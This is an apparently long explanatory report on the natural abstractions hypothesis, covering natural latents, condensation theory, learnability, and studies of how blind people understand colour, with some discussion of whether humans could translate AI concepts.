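The post attributes convergence partly to the need to save computation. Computation uses energy, so every physical learner has limits and benefits from compressing what it knows. As with Wentworth's water bottle, a learner that treats an apple as a single object can often replace about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom with a few variables. Similarly, a learner that knows 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't need to relearn it for sheep, coins and photons. Because this pressure is so widespread, the post predicts that the concept of bodies in space will appear in animal brains, human brains, vision networks and even video compression software.

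The rest comes from surroundings that learners share to different degrees. All learners are subject to the same physics, but only some live at the human scale (around a metre, a second and a kilogram), rely on vision as people do, or learn from data that humans have made. The post therefore predicts that any aliens would have concepts of arithmetic, geometry, causes and approximate objects. If they also live at our scale and in similar surroundings, they should have something like our concepts of liquids, containers, tools and perhaps markets. They would probably have to study Earth to learn the concepts of apples, chairs, money and promises.

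Wentworth could accept nearly all of that forecast, which is why most of the existing evidence can't distinguish between the two views. The post disputes the inference he draws. Similar learners may converge because they are under similar pressure, so their convergence doesn't show that the abstraction is a feature of the world. The agreement may also be more fragile than it seems, as with image classifiers that agree with people about ordinary photographs but disagree about slightly altered ones. And concepts may build on one another, as the shark's shape builds on its backbone, so a learner that lacks the lower-level concepts may never reach the higher ones.

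### Which pressures have to be shared

A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* doubts that the two views really differ. The commenter argues that the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use time and space efficiently, and that practically every learner is under both. If so, "convergent under shared pressures" and "natural" pick out much the same abstractions. Learners with different senses would still converge on many of them, though they would also have a few of their own. The commenter adds that if learners had to share more than these two pressures, the hypothesis would be too weak to be worth caring about.

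Kulveit and rosehadshar provide some support for this reply, perhaps unintentionally. They guess that alien scientists from another universe, given only digital models of Earth's animals and some evolutionary history, could work out a decent amount of our physics from cases of convergent evolution. If they're right, convergence is evidence about the world. Sharks and dolphins, for example, are alike because they face the same selection pressure, which comes largely from the properties of water.

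Still, the pressures to predict and to economise differ between learners. Every learner has to economise, but some have much less room than others. In Harwood's game, the penalty on long programs is a pressure towards economy, and whether the top half became a concept depended on how strong the penalty was. Learners also differ in what they need to predict. A and B were equally economical and still had no concept in common. The reply works best for things that nearly every learner has to predict and that no learner can model in full detail. Solid objects at the human scale fit this description, but a concept of interest mainly to one species, or to a system with far more memory, may not.

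In another exchange under the post, one commenter argued that natural concepts require a natural way of measuring similarity, and that learners might agree only because they happen to measure it in similar ways. If concepts are clusters of similar things, then which concepts are economical depends on how a learner measures similarity. For example, colours that form a tight cluster when described by their amounts of red, green and blue can be scattered when described by hue, saturation and lightness.

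A defender replied that information theory avoids the problem. In the defender's example, points are drawn at random from two overlapping bell curves in the plane, which is then smoothly stretched and bent until no clusters are visible. The shortest description of the points still involves two sources, so a learner can recover the two groups from the data whichever coordinates it uses.

The example still depends on the learner because it relies on the word "shortest". Smooth stretching and bending can turn almost any spread of points into almost any other, and can even turn two bell curves into one. So the points alone don't settle whether they came from two sources with one kind of bending or one source with another kind. To decide, a learner has to find one kind of bending simpler than the other. The defender is right that some of the mathematics doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates,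 since the information one quantity carries about another doesn't change when we relabel either of them. But the preference for simple explanations is an inductive bias, and two learners with different biases could look at the same points and count different numbers of groups.

### Where the views disagree about people

On Wentworth's view, a learner qualifies on its own by becoming capable enough. On Harwood's view, a learner qualifies only relative to another learner, so humans may qualify relative to chimpanzees but not relative to some future machine, in which case the machine would not qualify relative to humans either. On the moderate view, humans qualify as long as they and the other learner are in the same basin.

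All three views predict that people will agree with one another about everyday things, and that AI systems trained on human data will pick up many human concepts. Evidence of that kind doesn't help to choose between them. They disagree about less familiar cases:

| Case | World-based view | Shared pressures | Similar learners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A highly capable system in our environment with very different goals | Uses nearly all the natural abstractions, including those people use | Shares objects and numbers with us; the rest depends on its training and design | Shares our concepts only where its goals happen to need them |
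| A system with vastly more memory and computing power than a brain | Still uses the same abstractions, because full detail remains out of reach | May leave the basin if it no longer needs to compress as we do | May drop our summaries and treat cases one by one |
| A concept that only a machine has found | People can pick it up when they need to | People can learn it if they have the concepts it builds on | People can learn it only by making it a goal, and only if their brains can hold it |

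The strong version looks weakest in the entry on memory. A brain-sized computer can easily hold 72 rules for 36 pixels, but no computer could hold a separate rule for every arrangement of the particles in an apple. More memory therefore lets a learner do without summaries only in a small world or a small part of a large one.

Concepts about the learner itself support Harwood's view better. Yudkowsky, despite his pessimism, wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects AI and human concepts to differ much more when they mix facts about the world with facts about the system's own workings. A machine might have no notion of "easy to understand", for example, because easiness isn't in the environment and the machine may have nothing like effort. People use many such concepts, which are poor candidates for natural abstractions on any of the three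 views.

"Good" may also be natural only to some learners. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, led some people to believe that training can find a general and perhaps natural abstraction of goodness. If the abstraction is only convergent, the model's idea of good and ours could match in a great many situations but differ once something optimises hard for goodness. A commenter who studies the question through evolution suggests that human cultures converge on moral ideas because people are intelligent social primates who cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, and that intelligent creatures with the social life of ants might not share those ideas. The commenter who argued that the important pressures are universal also guesses that "good" is not a natural abstraction, though it might become one for a learner that has to predict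 humans.

The third row of the table suggests an experiment, most of which another commenter describes. One learner labels a set of examples, a second learner is trained on those labels, and we check whether the second labels new examples as the first would. With yes-or-no labels and k new examples, there are 2ᵏ ways to continue, all consistent with the training data, so the chance of agreeing on 20 new examples by luck is about one in a million. The commenter had neural networks in mind, but the second learner could also be a person. If people could correctly label new examples of a concept that an AI system found by itself, in a domain where they had no similar goals or training, that would be strong evidence against Harwood's view. If they failed, a defender of the world-based view could still say that the concept wasn't natural, but would have to explain how anyone could have known that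 in advance.

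## What the mathematics requires of two learners

None of the three views includes a proof that two learners will share a concept. The theory of natural latents comes closest. In it, Wentworth and Lorell leave aside how learners get their concepts and give a short set of conditions that guarantee translation between them, so we can check whether people meet each condition.

### Same predictions, different models

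The main obstacle, popularised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in the 1970s, is that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions and still describe the world in quite different terms. Suppose two thermometers hang in a room. One person explains why they agree by the temperature of the room, which each thermometer measures with a small error. Another person has no concept of temperature but has learned how likely each reading of the second thermometer is, given any reading of the first. If both people have learned the pattern accurately, no pair of readings will favour one model over the other.

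Wentworth and Lorell study two Bayesian agents, learners that hold beliefs as probabilities and update them by the rules of probability. The agents, Alice and Bob, have models M^A and M^B of the same surroundings. Both models cover two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be the states of a system in two places or at two times. Each model also has a latent variable, Λ^A or Λ^B, an unobserved quantity that the agent uses to explain the observables, as the first person uses temperature. The agents make the same predictions, so P[X₁, X₂ | M^A] = P[X₁, X₂ | M^B], but their latents may have nothing obvious in common. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out hers.

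### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between the observables if, once we know Λ, neither observable tells us anything more about the other:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

The bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls. Earlier rolls help a gambler predict later ones only because they reveal the bias, so a gambler who already knows the bias can ignore them.

A latent is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, since almost any patch shows the colour.

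A natural latent has both properties. Mediation ensures that it includes everything the observables have in common, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of two well-separated chunks of the gas, each with a huge number of molecules. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either chunk. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the state of the other, because chaos has destroyed every other connection between them.

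Many useful quantities have only one of the two properties. The genes and upbringing that two sisters share explain why their heights are correlated, but nobody can work out those genes from one sister's height. Conversely, either chunk of gas is enough to determine whether the temperature is above 20°C, but that fact doesn't mediate, because the chunks also have the same exact temperature.

The conditions rarely hold perfectly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure, in bits, how far a latent falls short of them. The mediation error, ε_med, is the dependence between X₁ and X₂ that remains once we know Λ. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the uncertainty about the latent that remains when we know only the less informative observable.

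### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

By the central theorem, Λ determines Λ′ if Λ mediates between the observables X₁ and X₂ and Λ′ is redundant over them. The exact case has a short proof. Redundancy means that Λ′ equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Given any value of Λ, Λ′ is therefore independent of itself, which is possible only if it takes a single value.

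When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

H(Λ′ | Λ) is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ. To see where the terms come from, suppose this person is then shown X₁. Their remaining uncertainty about Λ′ is at most ε_red, because X₁ nearly determines Λ′. What they learned about Λ′ from X₁ is at most what they learned about X₂ from it, which is at most ε_med, plus what they would still not know about Λ′ after seeing X₂, which is at most another ε_red.

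If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any latent of Bob's that mediates must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that among latents that mediate, only natural ones have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, like the person who predicts one thermometer from the other, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂. For the guarantee to hold in that case, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant. If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, and translation works in both directions.

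For an AI system's model to contain a human concept, the concept needs only to be redundant, but the system's model has to explain all the dependence between the observables, which a highly capable system may well manage. For a human model to contain an AI system's concept, the person's model has to explain all the dependence, which is a much harder test for a person than having a redundant concept.

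Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the person has the information that determines the concept. Bob's latent X₁ determines Alice's temperature, but Bob may never have thought of temperature and may be unable to calculate it, just as someone can have a large number and be unable to find its prime factors. The theorem doesn't show that Bob uses the concept, could find it or could learn it, which are the three ways to meet a scope condition.

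### Two thousand coin flips

In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches of flips are the observables. The bias mediates between them exactly, so ε_med = 0.

The median is nearly redundant, since the second batch usually has the same median as the first. The exceptions are coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips give the bias to within about 0.03, so around 6% of coins are too close to fair to infer the first batch's median from the second. Roughly one bit of uncertainty remains in those cases, or about 0.06 bits averaged over all coins (0.058 by exact calculation).

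The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias is missing at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of the median. Before any flips, heads and tails are equally likely to win, so the median carries about one bit, and the bias supplies nearly all of it. (The true figure is better still. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy terms is needed.)

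A person's imperfect model of the coin might leave 0.5 bits of dependence between the batches unexplained. That is a small part of the nearly 4 bits the batches share, but it raises the bound to 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.62 bits. The theorem then guarantees the person less than half of a one-bit concept.

The person may do much better than the bound. Someone who sorts coins into sixteen equal grades of bias, instead of tracking the exact bias, leaves roughly half a bit unexplained but misses only about 0.06 bits of the median, because the grade nearly always shows which side the coin favours. Someone else might remember exactly how lopsided each coin is but forget, for half of the coins, which side it favours. They also leave about half a bit unexplained, but they lose about half of the median. Knowing the size of the gap in a person's model is therefore not enough to know which concepts the gap affects.

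### Whether people meet the assumptions

The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the chosen observables, X₁ and X₂. People don't carry exact probability distributions in their heads, but the assumption allows the agents to disagree about everything else. For example, a person's predictions and a climate model's can differ for next century's rainfall and still match for the temperature at opposite ends of a room.

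*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) points out that close agreement between two learners may not be enough for one to translate the other's latents. Suppose Alice believes that two messages of 1,000 random bits are unrelated. Bob agrees, except that he allows a 1% chance that the second message is a copy of the first. Alice needs no latent, while Bob needs one that records the shared message when there is a copy and is otherwise blank. Bob's latent carries about 10 bits on average and has a redundancy error of only about 0.08 bits, so it is a good natural latent under his beliefs, but Alice has nothing to translate it into.

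This matters most when a machine predicts better than a person. A more capable system will often have noticed a rare regularity that people have missed, and its concept of that regularity is one a person would want translated. The person could match the system's predictions by trusting its forecasts, but still wouldn't know why the observables are related. If the person can't measure one of the observables, the theorem doesn't apply.

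The agents also have to divide the world into the same parts. The theorem doesn't cover two learners that agree about every prediction but divide the world into different variables. People and machines can easily agree on places and times, but the choice of parts still affects which concepts count as natural. If the parts of a dog are single atoms, "dog" isn't redundant, because a carbon atom in a dog is no different from one in a cat. If the parts are pieces of tissue large enough to contain DNA, "dog" comes much closer to being redundant.

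People are probably weakest on the third assumption, that the model explains all the dependence between the observables. A person who knows the temperature of a room can explain nearly everything that two distant patches of its air have in common, but will do badly with the weather in two cities or the prices of two shares, where many small influences act on both. Wentworth and Lorell don't estimate how much dependence people's models leave unexplained. The coin example suggests that the amount matters a good deal, because half a bit of unexplained dependence can remove most of the guarantee for a simple yes-or-no concept.

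The last assumption is that a natural latent exists. This depends on the observables and the shared predictions about them, regardless of which latents the learners use. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when some quantity can be computed from either observable and the observables are independent given that quantity. Approximate ones are more common and often depend on having enough data in each part. If Carol's batches had one flip each, the second flip would match the first with probability 2/3. The redundancy error of the first flip would be 0.92 bits and the bound 1.84 bits, which is useless for a variable that carries one bit. Grouping observables can improve the bound. For example, a thousand rolls of a loaded die give a poor bound when treated as a thousand observables, but a much better one when split into two groups of 500. Wentworth and Lorell also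 expect quantities that persist while everything else is scrambled, like the energy of a gas, to be natural latents between a system's earlier and later states.

### Noisy concepts and a broken proof

Redundancy, as defined above, seems too strict for human concepts in another way. A person's sense of how warm a room is fluctuates, so it isn't an exact function of the air in any part of the room. Wentworth and Lorell originally worked with a looser kind of natural latent, called stochastic, which may contain some randomness of its own as long as either observable alone gives as much information about it as both together. They found that its guarantees were much less satisfying, and their 2025 paper uses the strict version, which they call deterministic.

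The claim connecting the two versions is that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors not much larger. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof, but its authors later added a note that one step was invalid and that they couldn't repair it. A related result also failed. In October 2025, Lorell reported in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had found an error in a theorem he and Wentworth had published about two months earlier.

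Lorell's replacement theorem measures errors by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which never exceeds one bit, whereas the older measure, Kullback-Leibler divergence, can be infinite. An error that is small on the new scale can be large on the old one, so we can't insert the new errors into the bound for mediators. Harwood, who is sceptical about natural abstractions, kept trying with Gillen to prove the original claim. One small result in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* is that any latent computed from X₁ and X₂ together has redundancy errors no larger than H(X₂ | X₁) and H(X₁ | X₂). This helps when each observable nearly determines the other, which isn't true in most interesting cases.

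In August 2026, Wentworth and Lorell published a new proof that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. The theorem about mediators holds without this result, but the new proof makes the theorem easier to apply to people. If a person's noisy concept is a stochastic natural latent, then a deterministic one also exists, and the noisy concept approximately determines it because the noisy concept is a mediator. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* also describes a practical benefit, which is that researchers can search a dataset for three variables that each mediate between the other two, and then compute what the three have in common.

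### Condensation

A natural latent is a single block of information, whereas people's concepts come in layers, such as animal, dog and this particular dog. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) deals with many latents at once. Demski (2025) explains it in a review called *Condensation*, using the example of an information desk. A clerk answers visitors' questions from notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of them. The aim is to arrange the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible. Material that several answers share should therefore go into one notebook labelled with all of those questions.

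In the mathematical version, the questions become "given" variables and the notebooks become latents. Each latent has a scope, the set of givens it contributes to, and the latents that contribute to a given must together be enough to reconstruct it. A model's score on a set of questions is the total information in the latents that contribute to any of them, not counting what latents of wider scope already supply. The score can never be less than the information in the answers. A model that reaches this minimum for every possible set of questions is a perfect condensation.

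Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then drawn at random from two on that topic, cat and dog or hammer and saw. The whole thing contains four bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The cost depends on how a learner files them:

| Way of filing | Bits read for one word | For two words | For three words |
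| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each word by itself | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one block | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic once, then each choice of word | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only the third way of filing has a separate concept of the topic, and only it reaches the minimum everywhere.

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) describes Eisenstat's proof about two learners that both condense perfectly. For any scope, the collection of all latents in one learner's model with that scope or a wider one that includes it determines the corresponding collection in the other's, and vice versa. The individual latents need not match. One learner might record whether the first word belongs to the pair "cat, hammer" or the pair "dog, saw", while another records whether it belongs to "cat, saw" or "dog, hammer". Neither record alone determines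 the other, but each does when combined with the topic, which both learners have.

Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result, in which a single latent holds everything the givens share. They also give the conditions for a perfect condensation, which resemble redundancy and mediation. Each given must determine every latent that contributes to it, and the latents must depend on one another only through latents of wider scope. For imperfect condensations, Eisenstat proves an approximate version, which he calls the objectivity theorem. It allows information to leak between neighbouring concepts, so a learner may need a slightly larger collection of the other learner's latents to recover one of its own.

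Perfect condensation isn't always possible. It fails, for example, for two fair coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of the three variables are independent, so no latent that varies can be worked out from each of two variables on its own, and a perfect condensation would have no shared latents. The learner would then have to store the three variables separately, which takes three bits, although any two determine the third and all three together contain only two bits of information. The relationship among the three is real and easy for a person to grasp, but no concept in the theory corresponds to it.

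Eisenstat assumes less than Wentworth about whether there is one correct way to see the world. According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective and is more interested in what different agents can have in common. Demski adds that Eisenstat's mathematics still picks out a correct set of latents when its conditions hold. One condition is that the agents already share a few variables, which Demski (2026) notes in *Condensation and relevance* is an assumption natural latents make too.

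Condensation has an obvious weakness as an account of human thinking because it doesn't count the clerk's mental work. It doesn't limit storage either, so the clerk can keep any number of notebooks. Demski also finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial. If clerks could work out which notebooks to fetch, the most efficient system would have a separate compressed answer for every possible set of questions, with no shared concepts. He suggests that a better theory would balance the amount of storage against the effort of retrieval. That would suit people, who have to limit both, but nobody has shown that the agreement result would still hold.

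Eisenstat (2026) has since tried to relax the conditions. *Research directions in condensation* defines an "almost perfect" condensation, in which a learner can recover a latent from any large enough group of the observations that the latent contributes to, instead of from any single one. His example is a collection of loaded dice rolled many times. Each observation is the sum of two rolls, and the latents are the dice's hidden biases. If the latents' scopes differ enough, he expects two learners' latents to match one to one. Otherwise, a small set of one learner's latents determines each latent of the other.

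He also explains why even this is too strict for ordinary scenes. Suppose one latent describes the rough shape of a tree and others describe its branches. If the branches are tiny compared with the tree, an observer can recover the tree's shape without looking at any particular branch, and the two kinds of latent stay separate. This fails if a branch is large, because someone who hasn't seen it doesn't quite know the tree's shape. Much of what people see has parts that are neither negligible nor separate.

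In a random walk, for example, two observers may instead remember different landmarks. One remembers where the walker was halfway through, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on, while the other divides the time at different points. Each observer can still estimate any of the other's landmarks fairly well from a few of their own. Eisenstat asks whether this few-to-one relation is the best anyone can prove here. If human and machine concepts were related this way, people could still follow a machine's concepts, but would often need several of their own to express one.

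The theory is also hard to try out because it describes good sets of concepts but gives no method for finding them. Kirchner used the score to compare ways of extracting features from small language models, and it ranked them sensibly on the openings of children's stories. He hadn't yet tested whether two representations that score well agree with each other, the prediction relevant to natural abstractions.

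### What both theories leave out

Alice, Bob and the clerk have finished learning before the mathematics starts. Carol knows the right probabilities for 2,000 flips, and that the coin's bias never changes, because the example supplies both. A real learner would need a strong prior to get that far, as an infant does to learn words. The theorems don't specify how many observations a learner needs, how much computation it takes to find a latent, or whether a learner with a particular bias will find it.

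Vanessa Kosoy, who leads research on a learning-theoretic approach to AI alignment, argued in response to Chan and colleagues' review that the hypothesis's supporters need to study which abstractions can be learned at all, since the hypothesis is about what minds learn. Learning theory divides that question into sample complexity, the number of observations a learner needs, and computational complexity, the amount of calculation it needs. A person could meet every condition in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem and still have too few observations, or be unable to do enough calculation, to learn an abstraction. Without results about learnability, the theory can't predict what a real learner will do. Those results wouldn't be enough by themselves, because other abstractions might be just as easy to learn.

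Wentworth and Lorell offer an informal reason to expect learners to arrive at natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables, so it should suit a learner that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel. It is also the largest variable that is redundant across the observables, so it should be useful to a learner some of whose inputs are missing or wrong. People face both pressures, because their memory is limited and their senses are unreliable. But the argument applies only where a natural latent exists, and it doesn't show that the pressures are strong enough to overcome a learner's other habits.

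Kosoy also sketched a theorem that would cover learning over time. Each of two agents moves through a sequence of increasingly refined beliefs as it gathers observations or gains computing power. Under the theorem, for any stage one agent reaches, the other would eventually reach a stage at least as refined, and vice versa. She pointed out that even this would not be enough for the hypothesis. The agents would come to believe in the same world but might organise those beliefs differently, which brings back Quine's problem. She suggested that a sufficient theory would also have to describe the economical languages in which efficient learners must represent what they know. She regards Wentworth's graphical models as a candidate for such a language, though probably not quite the right one.

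## Whether human observations suffice

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem covers only things that both learners can measure, and human senses are limited. We cannot see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, and some people have no sight or hearing. If a learner's senses permanently limited its concepts, humans could not learn many natural abstractions.

### A colour camera and a grey one

The illustration below, made for this report, uses Harwood's pair of cameras, one colour and one black-and-white, to measure how much information a learner loses when it lacks a sense. Suppose a ball is red or blue with equal chance, and both colours are equally bright. Two learners, one with each camera, photograph each ball from the front and from the back. In the colour pictures the two sides always match, and the learner can explain this with a one-bit latent variable, the ball's colour. In the grey pictures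 every ball looks the same from every side, so the second learner has nothing to explain and its latent carries no information about colour. More memory or more photographs won't help, because none of the grey pictures contain any information about colour.

Now someone puts a red filter in front of the grey camera. The filter passes red light and blocks blue, so red balls come out pale and blue ones black, and the grey learner's latent carries the full bit. The sensor is unchanged, but the filter converts the difference in colour into a difference in brightness, which the sensor can register.

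An imperfect filter can also do the job, but the learner then needs some theory to go with it. Suppose the balls may also be bright or dim, again with equal chance, and the filter lets through all the red light and half of the blue. The balls then have these brightnesses in the pictures:

| Ball | Without the filter | With the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bright red | 2 | 2 |
| Dim red | 1 | 1 |
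| Bright blue | 2 | 1 |
| Dim blue | 1 | ½ |

Through the filter, a dim red ball looks the same as a bright blue one. Half of all balls are of these two kinds, so the filtered picture alone gives only half a bit of information about colour on average. The filter darkens blue balls and leaves red ones unchanged, so a learner can get the whole bit if it thinks to compare the filtered and unfiltered pictures.

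### Instruments as extra senses

People used to be in the grey camera's position for most of the spectrum. They got out of it much as Soto describes, by using distinctions they could already make to reach new ones. William Herschel discovered infrared this way in 1800. While measuring how strongly different colours of sunlight heat a thermometer, he found that the thermometer also warmed up just beyond the red end of the spectrum, where he could see nothing.

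An instrument extends human observation only if people can build it, have a reason to build it, and can perceive its output. When Herschel discovered infrared radiation, he had a thermometer, a reason to place it beyond the red end of the visible spectrum, and a scale he could read.

People can usually take in an instrument's output when it consists of a few numbers, but some instruments produce far more than a human sense can handle. *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* describes several attempts to replace one sense with another. A grid on the forehead turns video into touch, another on the abdomen varies the strength of its vibration with the distance to nearby surfaces, and a vest turns sound into vibrations on the skin. But the skin has poor spatial resolution, and conveying everything the inner ear picks up would take several thousand vibrating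 elements.

An abstraction is much easier to convey than raw data because it is smaller. The six or so numbers that summarise the position of a water bottle could be sent over almost any channel. But someone or something has to compute the summary first. If a machine does this, people who read its output can learn the concepts it reports but have little chance of finding others, because the machine has discarded the data in which they might have found them.

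### How an observer discovers that something is missing

People will look for a new instrument only if they suspect that they are missing something. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate*, give a precise account of when an observer can tell that something is missing. A macrostate is a group of exact physical states that look alike to someone who measures only a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature. Physicists have long disagreed about whether these groups are facts about matter or reflect the observer's ignorance, but neither view is enough by itself. The groups can't reflect only ignorance, because losing track of an ice cube's molecules is not what makes it melt. They can't be purely objective either, because that would require a single correct level of description, and physicists successfully describe the same liquid both by its overall properties and by how its density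 varies from place to place.

Shalizi and Moore's answer is that the observer's measurements set the candidates and the system's dynamics select among them. An observer starts with quantities that they can measure and that interest them, and records how these change. Two histories of measurements, h and h′, belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for everything the observer will measure later:

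P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

Wentworth's theorem about late goals uses the same rule to group observations. The result is the coarsest grouping that keeps all the information useful for predicting the observer's own measurements, and each set of measurements has only one such grouping.

The observer can then compare these groups with the current measurements. For a gas near equilibrium, the pressure, volume and temperature already determine the group, so no variable is missing. If the past still helps with prediction, the observer lacks a variable. A magnetic material, for example, responds to a magnetic field differently depending on which fields it was in before. An observer can keep track of that history or measure the material's magnetisation instead. The dynamics can also show that a distinction is unnecessary. In some liquid crystals, the rod-shaped molecules line up but have no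 front or back. An observer who records which way they point will find that the difference between opposite readings is random and has no consequences, and can merge the two.

Much of this supports Wentworth. Once observers have chosen what to measure, their wishes don't affect which variables they need to add or drop. Observers who fill the same gap in different ways also end up agreeing. Someone who knows the pressure and volume of an ideal gas can complete the description by measuring its temperature or by counting its molecules, and gets the same macrostates either way. The resulting variables can also be much easier to predict than the full detail. For a cubic centimetre of argon, Shalizi and Moore calculate that 87% of the information in its energy helps predict its energy a millisecond later. About half of the information in the exact state of the molecules helps predict their exact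 state, even a nanosecond later.

Soto's point about sensors still holds, because observers who start from different measurements can reach different macrostates. The process also stops once the observer can predict its variables' future values from their current ones, even if it is missing a lot. In the simplest version of the camera example, the grey learner's pictures never vary, so it predicts them perfectly and has no reason to try a filter.

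Suppose instead that the balls are berries, that red ones are sweet and blue ones sour, and that the grey learner can taste them. Among berries that look identical to it, half turn out to be sour. If each bush bears berries of only one colour, the learner can notice that berries from the same bush taste the same. By remembering which bushes have sour berries, it recovers the bit of information about colour without a filter. It also has a reason to look for an instrument that would work on a bush it hasn't tried.

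People therefore have a reason to look for a hidden quantity if it leaves a trace in something they already measure, and they can mostly do without one that never does. But a trace doesn't ensure that anyone can build an instrument to measure the quantity, and Shalizi and Moore say there is no guarantee that experiments can reach the missing variable. Some disordered magnets, called spin glasses, can take geological ages to settle into equilibrium at low temperatures. Nobody lives long enough to study a settled sample, so physicists study how samples age instead.

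### Colour without sight

Like the grey camera, some people cannot see things that others can. According to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, red-green colour blindness affects around 8% of men and 0.6% of women of European descent, who may confuse red with brown or pink with grey. They can still name colours, and they use the same language and traffic lights as everyone else. People blind from birth have no colour vision. The philosopher John Locke thought such a person might learn that marigolds are yellow but would never understand colour.

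In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with 20 adults blind from birth and 19 sighted adults. Participants named the usual colours of 54 kinds of object. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how likely two objects of the same kind, such as two lemons or two cars, were to have the same colour. Kim and colleagues repeated the rating task with invented objects from an imaginary island, according to Barratt's summary for the British Psychological Society.

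The blind participants agreed much less about the colours of particular things. Only about half of them called bananas yellow and polar bears white, whereas all the sighted participants did. Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (2021) reports that several blind participants thought polar bears were black to help them absorb heat. They reasoned sensibly about what colour does but reached the wrong answer, and a sighted person could find the right one by looking.

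Sighted and blind participants agreed much more closely on how colours vary. Both groups judged two lemons more likely to match than two cars, and both also expected two stop signs, whose colour has a purpose, to match. Across manufactured objects, the ratings rose with how much colour mattered to the object's function, with a correlation of 0.55 for sighted participants and 0.60 for blind ones. Blind participants drew a somewhat weaker contrast between natural and manufactured things when the objects were familiar, but not when they were invented. Nobody could have told the participants what colour the invented objects were, so they must have relied on a general understanding of why things have the colours they do.

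Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, looked for the same kind of reasoning in a different task. They asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people to guess how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects would have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Forty of the sighted people served as a reference group. On average, the other sighted people's guesses correlated with the reference group's at 0.72, and the blind people's at 0.59. Blind and sighted people's guesses both closely followed how useful many colours would be for the object's purpose. Sight made more difference to the guessed gap in the number of colours within each pair. On that measure, the two sighted groups correlated at 0.86, and the blind and sighted groups at 0.51.

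Marina Bedny, senior author on both studies, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Locke's. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), she says that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about what colour things are.

This is good evidence that people can learn about a distinction their senses don't make when others explain it to them. But none of the participants had to discover colour on their own, because they grew up among sighted people who already had words for it and connected those words with ripeness, warning signs and children's books. If everyone were blind, someone would have to discover colour the way Herschel discovered infrared.

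People also don't always use what they know. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables, but did not use colour when they sorted the same items into groups. Sorting by shape, smell or taste makes sense for someone who has to ask what colour a fruit is. So a person can learn an abstraction when taught it and still not use it as sighted people do.

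### Language through touch

A person who is deaf and blind has to get language through touch. One way is Tadoma, in which the listener rests a hand on a speaker's face and feels the movements that produce speech. Reed (1996), in *The implications of the tadoma method of speechreading for spoken language processing*, reports that deaf-blind people have acquired a full range of spoken-language abilities by this method. Tadoma doesn't seem to require an unusual sense of touch, since Acoustics Today (2019) describes research in which people with normal sight and hearing became nearly as good as an experienced user after about 100 hours of practice.

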